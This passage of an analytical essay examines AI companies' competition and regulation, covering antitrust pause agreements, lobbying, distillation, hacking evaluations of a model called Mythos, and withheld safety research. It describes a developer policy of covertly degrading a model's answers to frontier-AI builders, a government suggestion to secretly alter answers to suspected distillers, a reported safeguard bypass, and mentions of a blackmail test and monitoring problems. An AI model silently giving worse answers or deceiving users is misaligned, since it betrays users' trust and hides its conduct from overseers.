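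Amodei's September call for companies to improve their models more slowly is Anthropic's most costly proposal and its least definite. It would cost Anthropic much more than the draft bill would, but it has yet to become a bill itself. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino said the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. This may be true, since the essay was only weeks old.

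OpenAI's national proposals are vaguer still. The company wants a "coherent national framework" that lets the government evaluate new models quickly, and has argued that developers need independent auditors if the government will not regulate them, ABC News reported. OpenAI has not said which models the framework would cover, so nobody can calculate whom it would burden.

### Agreements to slow down

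Companies could also slow down by agreement, without a law. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development, according to ABC News. Such talks are legally risky in the United States because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A joint pause could easily look like an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offence.

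Courts have good reason to be suspicious. In the earlier example, two firms each made 20 units and earned 400. If they agreed to make only 15 each, the price would rise from 60 to 70 and each would earn 450. Their customers would be worse off, and nobody would be safer. AI developers that paused together would save the cost of training their next models and could keep selling the current ones without fear that a better product would replace them.

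A real safety pause might affect profits in the same way as collusion, so an antitrust exemption would need to distinguish the two. Felstead suggests amending a law that protects joint research but currently excludes agreements to limit output. Under his proposal, companies could pause only in response to a specific danger, for a limited time, and through a process that outsiders could see and review. He also points to a 2015 law that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law.

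Most cooperation on safety would not involve a pause. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint tests, reports of accidents and near misses, and shared computing power for safety work, which would help smaller developers. Such sharing is hard to reconcile with a wish to raise competitors' costs. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of cooperation the law allows.

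The danger is that companies would share information with each other instead of with the public. AI developers that reported accidents to one another in confidence might, even without a formal agreement, stop publicising one another's failures, as the cigarette makers did after 1953. An exemption could guard against this by requiring them to send the same reports to a regulator.

A voluntary pause would bind only the companies that joined it. Competitors outside the agreement could catch up, which gives the members a commercial reason to ask for a law that binds everyone. They would also need such a law if they were pausing only for safety, because an outsider could still build the model they feared.

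### Money on both sides

Lonsdale complained that people close to Anthropic and OpenAI were funding groups that campaign for stricter AI rules. Opponents of those rules, including Lonsdale, have also spent heavily. He was among the first donors to Leading the Future, a group of political committees that started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Other early donors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI startups, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees.

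In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, an opposing group, started with commitments of at least $100 million. Both sides may have raised much more before the November elections.

The donations suggest that those who defend competition can have a financial interest in regulation, just as AI developers can, though they do not show who is right about it. Investors in startups gain when startups have fewer rules to follow. Brockman's donation also makes it difficult to treat OpenAI as a consistent supporter of strict regulation, since its president was helping to pay for a campaign against such rules.

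### Which proposals would raise rivals' costs

The table shows which developers each of the main proposals would burden and what it would cost the company behind it.

| Proposal | Developers it would burden | Cost to the company proposing it | Fit with raising rivals' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales to China (Anthropic) | Chinese | Very low | Strong |
| Compulsory tests above a capability threshold (Anthropic) | All near the frontier, perhaps open-weight ones most | Moderate | Partial |
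| Evaluations every 120 days in Massachusetts (Anthropic) | Those with revenue above $500 million | Moderate | Weak |
| Yearly audits on the Illinois model (OpenAI) | Large ones | Low | Weak |
| Leaked federal draft (Anthropic) | Frontier developers, lightly | Low | Weak |
| Legally binding slowdown (Amodei) | The leaders | High | Weak |

The chip limits best fit the description of a competitive weapon because they make training more expensive for Chinese developers without restricting Anthropic's supply. Amodei says supporting them has hurt Anthropic commercially, and it may well have lost the company some goodwill among chipmakers. The limits also follow from his view that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would be the greatest danger. Someone who shares that view should support them even if they make Anthropic richer.

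In Massachusetts the fit is poor because the companies that have to pay are among the richest in the world. The evaluations are a fixed cost, and a few of them a year will not drive Google out of the market. Anthropic could still expect to gain if it thinks independent evaluators will judge its models safer than OpenAI's, because their public reports would give customers a reason to switch. If the evaluators were right, Anthropic would be winning business by being safer.

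The leaked draft is almost the opposite of what the theory predicts. A company that wanted to burden its competitors would have asked for strict, licensed evaluators and a regulator able to tighten the rules, and the draft had neither. Its main commercial attraction was that it protected Anthropic and the other frontier developers from the states and the president. Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants rules only it can meet does not fit a bill that safety campaigners attacked for requiring too little.

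His charge is strongest against compulsory tests, whose effects depend on where the threshold is set and what counts as passing. Congress could remove much of the private advantage by paying for small developers' tests and letting an agency with no stake in the market set the threshold.

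## When do an AI developer's safeguards keep competitors out?

An AI developer can add a safeguard to its product without waiting for a law. Most safeguards target people who want to do harm, such as someone asking how to grow a virus, but in June 2026 Anthropic added one that targeted people who wanted to build AI models.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable is a public version of Mythos, a model the company had thought too dangerous for general sale because it was so good at finding software flaws. When someone asked Fable for help with hacking, or with certain kinds of biology and chemistry, a filter sent the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user.

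Anthropic had a different policy for questions about building frontier models, such as how to set up the computer systems that train them. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer less useful. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card passage in which Anthropic disclosed this and said the limits would "not be visible to the user".

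Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of answers affected at those organisations could have been much higher. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, Fable would have weakened about 30% of their answers. If they were heavy users and sent 1% of all traffic, it would have weakened about 3%.

Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that it worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It particularly feared helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also hinder the developers most willing to break those terms.

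Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it greatly strengthened "the argument that AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hampering everyone else's. Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, asked people to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to build competing software with its tools. He added that Anthropic had benefited from research Google gave away.

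In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted the open filters for hacking and biology but asked why Anthropic had not used one for AI research too. The difference made him think the AI research safeguard had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traced the outcry over the restriction to page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, so Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* was wrong to report that the documentation had not mentioned it. Anthropic is unlikely to have intended secret sabotage, since it published the restriction, but few customers read that far into the document.

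Anthropic gave up the secrecy the day after the release and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In its explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust, and so takes longer to build, because people can probe it. It said it had chosen a hidden one so that it could release Fable sooner and interfere with fewer harmless requests.

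Anthropic kept the restriction, but Fable now openly passes these requests to Opus 4.8, and programmers who connect their own software to Fable receive a reason for any refusal. Anthropic warned that it might block more harmless requests than before. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic also said the restriction was meant to keep Claude from helping foreign adversaries improve their chips.

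One heading in the revised system card still calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards". This may refer to the ban on competitive uses in Anthropic's terms, though critics could read it as an admission that the limits were meant to keep competitors out.

### Does withholding help make AI safer?

The restriction makes the most sense if AI models can greatly speed up AI research. A careless developer could then use Fable to build a dangerous model sooner, leaving everyone else less time to prepare. Howard objects that Anthropic kept Fable's help with AI research for itself.

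Suppose Northgate's model scores 100 on some measure of ability and Calder's scores 90. Each company can improve its model by 10 points a year on its own, or by 20 with help from Northgate's model.

| Who may use Northgate's model for AI research | Northgate's score after a year | Calder's score after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies | 120 | 110 |
| Only Northgate | 120 | 100 |
| Only Calder | 110 | 110 |
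| Neither company | 110 | 100 |

Anthropic's policy resembles the second row. If the danger comes from whichever model is most capable, keeping Calder out doesn't reduce it, because the best model still reaches 120. If the danger comes from Calder's weaker safeguards, the policy helps by holding Calder to 100. The policy also doubles Northgate's lead, from 10 points to 20.

Howard proposed the rule in the third row, which bars the leading company from using its own model for frontier research but lets everyone else use it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing. In the example it still advances, but only half as fast, because Northgate's staff can improve the model without its help. Calder catches up, which would worry anyone who thinks Calder is careless.

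Only the limit in the last row slows both companies, and it halves Northgate's expected progress. A developer's willingness to accept such a limit is therefore good evidence that it wants to slow AI research and not just its competitors. The legally binding slowdown that Amodei called for in September would be such a limit, but the Fable restriction was not.

Anthropic's assessment of the model weakens both the safety explanation and the commercial one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's extra safeguards, was not close to replacing its research scientists, and it had seen no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI. A smaller speed-up could still matter, but the less Fable helped with AI research, the less the restriction protected the public or hurt competitors.

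The restriction also fits the stated danger poorly. It depends on what someone asks, so a developer with excellent safeguards would get the same reduced help as one with none. Anthropic was already planning to give vetted biologists access to abilities that Fable withholds. A similar arrangement for AI developers who could prove they had good safeguards would have been easier to defend.

Secrecy made the policy worse without making it clearly safer. A researcher or independent evaluator who received a bad answer could not have told whether Fable was mistaken or Anthropic had weakened it.

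### Distillation

Competitors can also learn from a model through distillation, which means training a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

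Distillation is common and is not illegal in itself. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google distils its large Gemini models into smaller, cheaper ones. Academics also distil companies' models, and developers mostly accept this. Toner explains that the American companies object when a competitor distils their models to build a rival product, which breaches their terms of service.

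In a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, reported by Bloomberg, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

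Anthropic said it linked the accounts to the companies through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign.

Chinese developers almost certainly distil American models. Toner calls the evidence strong, and Reuters found Chinese researchers describing the practice in their own papers. In September, three US agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Toner thinks distillation probably isn't the main reason for China's progress, and two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that engineering, algorithms and data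 also mattered.

The safety argument is that the student may gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Suppose Calder trains its model on a million answers from Northgate's model to programming questions. Calder's model learns to program, and so gains some hacking skills. It does not learn to refuse to break into a hospital's computers, because Calder never asked Northgate's model to do that. Calder also doesn't get Northgate's filters or account monitoring.

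But Calder could have built an equally capable model from its own data and still left out the safeguards. Distillation lets Calder build the model sooner, and Calder decides how safe it will be. US government testers found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models, which gives some reason to worry about what at least one of the accused companies would decide. Someone concerned only about safeguards could let competitors distil a model as long as they added adequate protections, while someone concerned about competition would want to stop them either way.

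Anthropic says the three companies targeted the abilities that most distinguished Claude from other models, including coding and the use of software tools. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments developers charge for), 16 million answers would cost about $800,000 at the June price of Anthropic's Opus models. Toner puts the cost of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer cannot reproduce such a model from answers alone, but can use them to replace some expensive parts of the work of building one.

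*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using the distillation issue to suppress competition and of applying a double standard, since American companies distil models too. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes scepticism in the West as well, where commentators brought up complaints about how Anthropic had gathered its own training data. In 2025 Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books. This makes Anthropic a less sympathetic victim but doesn't affect whether its accusation against the Chinese companies is true.

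The charge of regulatory capture has more substance. Semafor reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pressed the US government to act, and that Trump officials responded by threatening sanctions. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would use sanctions and export controls against foreign companies that systematically copy American models, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Such measures would burden the Chinese competitors that undercut American developers on price, and would cost the American companies very little. But the companies did not need to capture American officials, who had their own reasons to want to slow China down.

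Anthropic also used its findings to defend limits on chip sales to China. It argued that people were wrong to see Chinese developers' rapid progress as proof that the limits had failed, because much of that progress came from distillation. This may be right, but it makes Anthropic's position hard to test, since Anthropic could credit the limits if Chinese models fall behind and blame distillation if they catch up. Outsiders would need to know how much distillation contributes, and Toner says public information does not settle that.

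OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that preventing distillation was ultimately "a technical question". Lambert suspects that developers can't fully protect their models without making them less useful, and thinks they would get more sympathy if they admitted it. If he is right, sanctions would shift part of the burden of protection from developers to the government.

The September advisory also revived the argument over Fable. The three agencies recommended that American developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, much as Anthropic had planned to do to people building frontier models. Suppose 100 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95 but also flags one in a thousand innocent accounts. About 1,000 innocent customers would get worse answers, more than ten for every distiller caught. The agencies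 suggested informing legitimate researchers, but a developer would not know to inform a customer it had mistaken for a distiller.

Toner warns that developers must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She argues that they could disclose most of what the public needs, such as the results of safety tests, without revealing trade secrets.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos

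Two months before Fable, Anthropic restricted access to an entire model. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Altman called Anthropic's warning about Mythos "fear-based marketing". He compared Anthropic to a company that announces it has built a bomb and is about to drop it, then offers to sell people a bomb shelter for $100 million. He had an interest in saying so, because OpenAI sells competing models and would lose customers if they believed no other model matched Mythos. Even if he was right about the marketing, the warning could still be true.

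Outside tests showed that the model was unusually capable. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

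The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version did better in May, finishing the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the first version had failed, in 3 of 10.

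These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a serious hacking tool, but not the impression that it was unique. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also far exceeded the institute's forecast of progress, though it did not perform as well as Mythos. Because a competitor was so close behind, the limited release could give defenders only a short head start.

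Anthropic probably lost sales by holding the model back. The decision kept models of this class off general sale for nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable. It also gave the chosen organisations an advantage over competitors that could not buy the model, which is hard to avoid when a company releases a dangerous product to only a few customers.

### The export restrictions on Fable

Ng argued that a company that markets its product as a bomb makes the government more likely to treat it as one. On 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure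 of complying.

The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon builds its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from having Fable taken off the market.

Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other companies' models could find them too. A coalition of security experts argued that weaker models had the same problem. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier model releases. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. That complaint is consistent with the draft bill *Politico* published in October, which would have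 required the government to persuade a court first.

The government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again in late June, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

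Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company expected the filter to block more of its customers' harmless coding requests as well, according to CyberScoop.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a failed safeguard is. A common scale could prevent another shutdown over a minor flaw. It would also give competitors a say in how seriously the government takes flaws in Anthropic's models.

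## Which AI harms do developers study, and what do they leave unpublished?

Rating failed safeguards on a common scale helps only with dangers that somebody has tested for. Developers choose most of the dangers to test for, and they decide how much to disclose about the results. Outsiders can read the published papers, but they rely mostly on leaks, interviews and former employees to learn about unpublished research.

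### What the companies publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "risk", then had a language model check the matches. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. An OpenAI model sorted these into eight categories, again from the title and abstract alone. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the researchers credited each institution with a share of it.

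Safety research made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend. Universities did most of the influential work on bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, so what the companies choose to study probably influences what other researchers study.

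The researchers also searched the whole collection for words related to risky uses of AI and to harms from products already on sale. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the companies severely neglect these subjects, but the universities did not do much better. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 of these papers instead of 67.

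The gap varies a lot by subject. In the table, 1.0 in the last column would mean that a subject made up the same share of each group's papers.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company share ÷ university share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 1.1 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.9 |
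| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 0.4 |

The companies wrote about false statements and coding errors at twice the universities' rate, but about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. Competition gives companies less reason to study misinformation because it mostly hurts people other than their customers, whereas faulty code drives customers away.

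These counts are rough. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety, so a paper on summarising hospital notes could count as research on a high-risk use. But the counts also miss many of the developers' safety tests, because the researchers excluded system cards. The researchers found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, though families had already sued the chatbot company Character.ai over such harms.

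The study also cannot show what companies did in private, or why. A company that ran a hundred internal studies of misinformation and published none would look the same as a company that never studied it.

### Four explanations for the gaps

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, fear of lawsuits and a preoccupation with human extinction. Another possibility is that companies and universities study what they are best equipped to study.

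If commercial interest explains the pattern, we would expect companies to study faults that lose them customers and say little about harms that would put people off all AI products. The figures on coding errors and misinformation fit this. We would also expect a company to publish less about a harm once it starts selling a product that causes it. Strauss and colleagues report that OpenAI's early papers dealt with misuse of released models and that it later focused more on extinction and profitable applications. Commercial interest may explain this shift, but so may changes in OpenAI's beliefs and staff over the same period.

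Differences in skills would also explain why companies lead on alignment, since their staff train the models and can examine them before release. They would also explain why universities, which have medical schools and political scientists, lead on medicine and misinformation. But skills and data do not explain why companies fail to lead in published research on harms in everyday use, since only they have full records of how customers use their products.

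Many AI researchers sincerely believe that catastrophe is the greatest danger. If that belief explains which subjects developers study, researchers who share it should choose the same subjects at universities and nonprofits that sell nothing. Strauss and colleagues trace alignment research to philosophers and university centres that worried about extinction. They mean this as a criticism, but it also supports the explanation based on belief.

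By spring 2025, AI companies faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits and had published only two papers that matched the search for copyright problems. Legal exposure gives companies a reason to publish least about the harms they are being sued over, but it may not explain this low count, because universities, which did not face those lawsuits, had published only three.

There is better evidence about social media companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes documents that four Meta employees gave to Congress. The employees alleged that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children using virtual-reality headsets, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. If the employees are right, some of the missing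 evidence was never collected or no longer exists, even inside Meta.

A law that protected companies from being sued over their own published findings would help show why they stay silent about harms in everyday use. Companies that were silent mainly for legal reasons should then publish more, while those protecting sales should change much less.

### Does talk of extinction displace present harms?

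Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the emphasis on extinction suits the companies. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she told the Associated Press in September 2026, complaining that dangers that already exist were being neglected, according to ABC News. Her main example was military AI, which she said people already use to kill.

One reply to the claim that OpenAI uses extinction risk to distract from present harms is that its staff work on those harms too. In July 2025, Calvin French-Owen wrote that during his time at the company he saw more work on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons than on theoretical ones such as AI seeking power. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes him and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to extinction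 risk. A company that wanted to use extinction as a distraction would have had little reason to resist publishing that research.

The warnings have also drawn attention to some present dangers. Amodei's essay relied on a real attack by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

None of this fully answers Shoker's claim, which was about public debate. OpenAI could employ hundreds of people to work on self-harm while its chief executive talks to the United Nations about catastrophe. To test her claim, someone would have to measure whether journalists and legislators pay less attention to present harms when companies talk more about extinction.

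### University research that companies pay for

Universities could study the harms that companies neglect, but companies fund some university research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

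These figures probably understate companies' involvement, since authors don't always acknowledge funding and the data end before the boom that followed ChatGPT. An earlier study that Gnewuch and Ruas cite found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies.

Company-funded papers may be cited more because companies fund the best researchers or pay for the computing power that makes a striking result possible, so a high citation rate does not show that the money biased anyone. But the heart-drug case showed that companies can influence a field by funding honest researchers whose methods already suit them, and extra citations for the funded papers would strengthen that influence.

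Companies can also demand stronger evidence of harm than of benefit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold of 10% in a study of its products' benefits for well-being. In a joint study of the 2020 US election, leaving Meta's platform appeared to reduce votes for Trump by 2.6%. This result would have passed the usual 5% threshold, but it failed after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The correction was good practice, but the corrected significance value, 7.6%, would still have passed the 10% threshold Meta used for benefits.

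### Reports of withheld work

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as saying that "strategic" papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. According to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that the rules saved researchers from wasted effort and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

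This is fairly strong evidence that the rules exist, because DeepMind defended them rather than denying them. It is weaker evidence about safety research, since the embargo covers generative AI in general. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, but Microsoft and three of the universities also published noticeably less.

Researchers said that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A company that wanted to use safety research as a weapon would have published the findings about OpenAI. DeepMind may have feared retaliation from OpenAI or worried about helping attackers.

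Such rules can lead staff to leave. Fortune (2026) reported that a quarter of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic. The research firm behind the figures thought the tighter rules might have made DeepMind less attractive, mainly because the departures and the rule changes happened at about the same time.

People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much it withholds. French-Owen wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished and that it "really should do more to get it out there". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company publishes most of its work relevant to extinction, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites an unnamed former policy researcher who said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Miles Brundage, another former employee, gave limits on publishing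 as one of his reasons for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

These accounts may all be true. French-Owen was describing all of OpenAI's safety work, much of it routine engineering, while Gao was describing a small research field. Together, the accounts are good evidence that OpenAI leaves a lot of safety work unpublished and moderate evidence that it sometimes discourages awkward papers, but they do not show how often it does so or whether the missing papers were important.

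The evidence about Anthropic comes mainly from two unnamed researchers there. One said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish but short of time. Unnamed employees' praise for their employer's policy is normally weak evidence, but Anthropic did publish the blackmail test in which its own model tied for the worst result.

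### Crash data as a competitive asset

Makers of self-driving cars keep useful safety information from each other. In *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), twelve employees at these companies described how they handled records of crashes and near misses. Sharing these records could help every company avoid the same accidents, but the companies rarely release more than the law requires.

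The employees saw knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage for their company. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution would be the first to reach the market. They also worried that the records would reveal how a company collects data and trains its software. One of them remarked that many companies' cars were meanwhile driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data.

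Twelve interviews are good evidence of how people in the industry think, but not of how many crashes secrecy causes. The comparison with AI developers is also imperfect. A self-driving car company usually has to show its cars are safe before selling rides, so a safety improvement may get it to market sooner. An AI developer can often release a model without such proof.

Even so, the study suggests that a developer may keep safety research secret to protect a competitive advantage rather than to hide faults. Suppose Northgate finds a training method that cuts its agent's leaks from 12 in 100 to 2 in 100. If it publishes the method, Calder can use it too, and Northgate loses a selling point. But Calder's customers will keep losing records if Northgate keeps the method secret. Northgate could truthfully advertise its low leak rate in either case, so its safety claims would not reveal what it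 was withholding.

Forcing Northgate to publish might not help in the long run. In Puller's model, companies stopped doing research when their competitors could easily copy it, and Northgate might never have looked for the method if it had expected to give it away.

### Good reasons to keep research private

Some secrecy protects the public. A prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a virus would help criminals if it were published before the developer had a fix. Research on how a model works internally may show others how to build a more powerful one. Developers also have reason to keep some test questions private, so that nobody trains a model on them.

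More speculatively, a model trained on many descriptions of AI deceiving people might learn to behave that way. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists this risk among several reasons for withholding work, but expresses doubt that it outweighs the benefits of publishing. The essay attributes most unpublished work to ordinary causes, such as lack of time or results too minor to justify a paper.

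The risk of helping attackers usually justifies withholding only part of a finding. A developer can withhold the wording of a dangerous prompt and still publish how often it works and which models are vulnerable. It can also share the full finding confidentially with a government or an independent evaluator.

In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Public descriptions of the agreement do not mention sharing methods for making models safer. This omission is consistent with the companies treating those methods as competitive assets, but the full text is not public and may be broader.

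### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders often learn about private research from the researchers themselves, so how a company treats them affects what becomes public. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently.

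The three published a letter on 8 October denying any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denying that they had told The Information about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access.

Korbak said the company told him only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.

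Wang said instead that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which the company had once let her access for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so.

OpenAI said the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" without giving details. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and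 wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has published neither the rules it says the three researchers broke nor evidence that they broke them. The researchers are describing their own conduct, and only OpenAI could confirm what it told them in private. OpenAI may also have had good reasons to dismiss one of them and poor reasons to dismiss another.

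Employees who work with outside evaluators have to decide every day which facts the evaluators need and which the company considers secret. Even if OpenAI is right, cautious colleagues will probably share less than its rules allow unless it explains what the three did wrong.

### How much disclosure differs among companies

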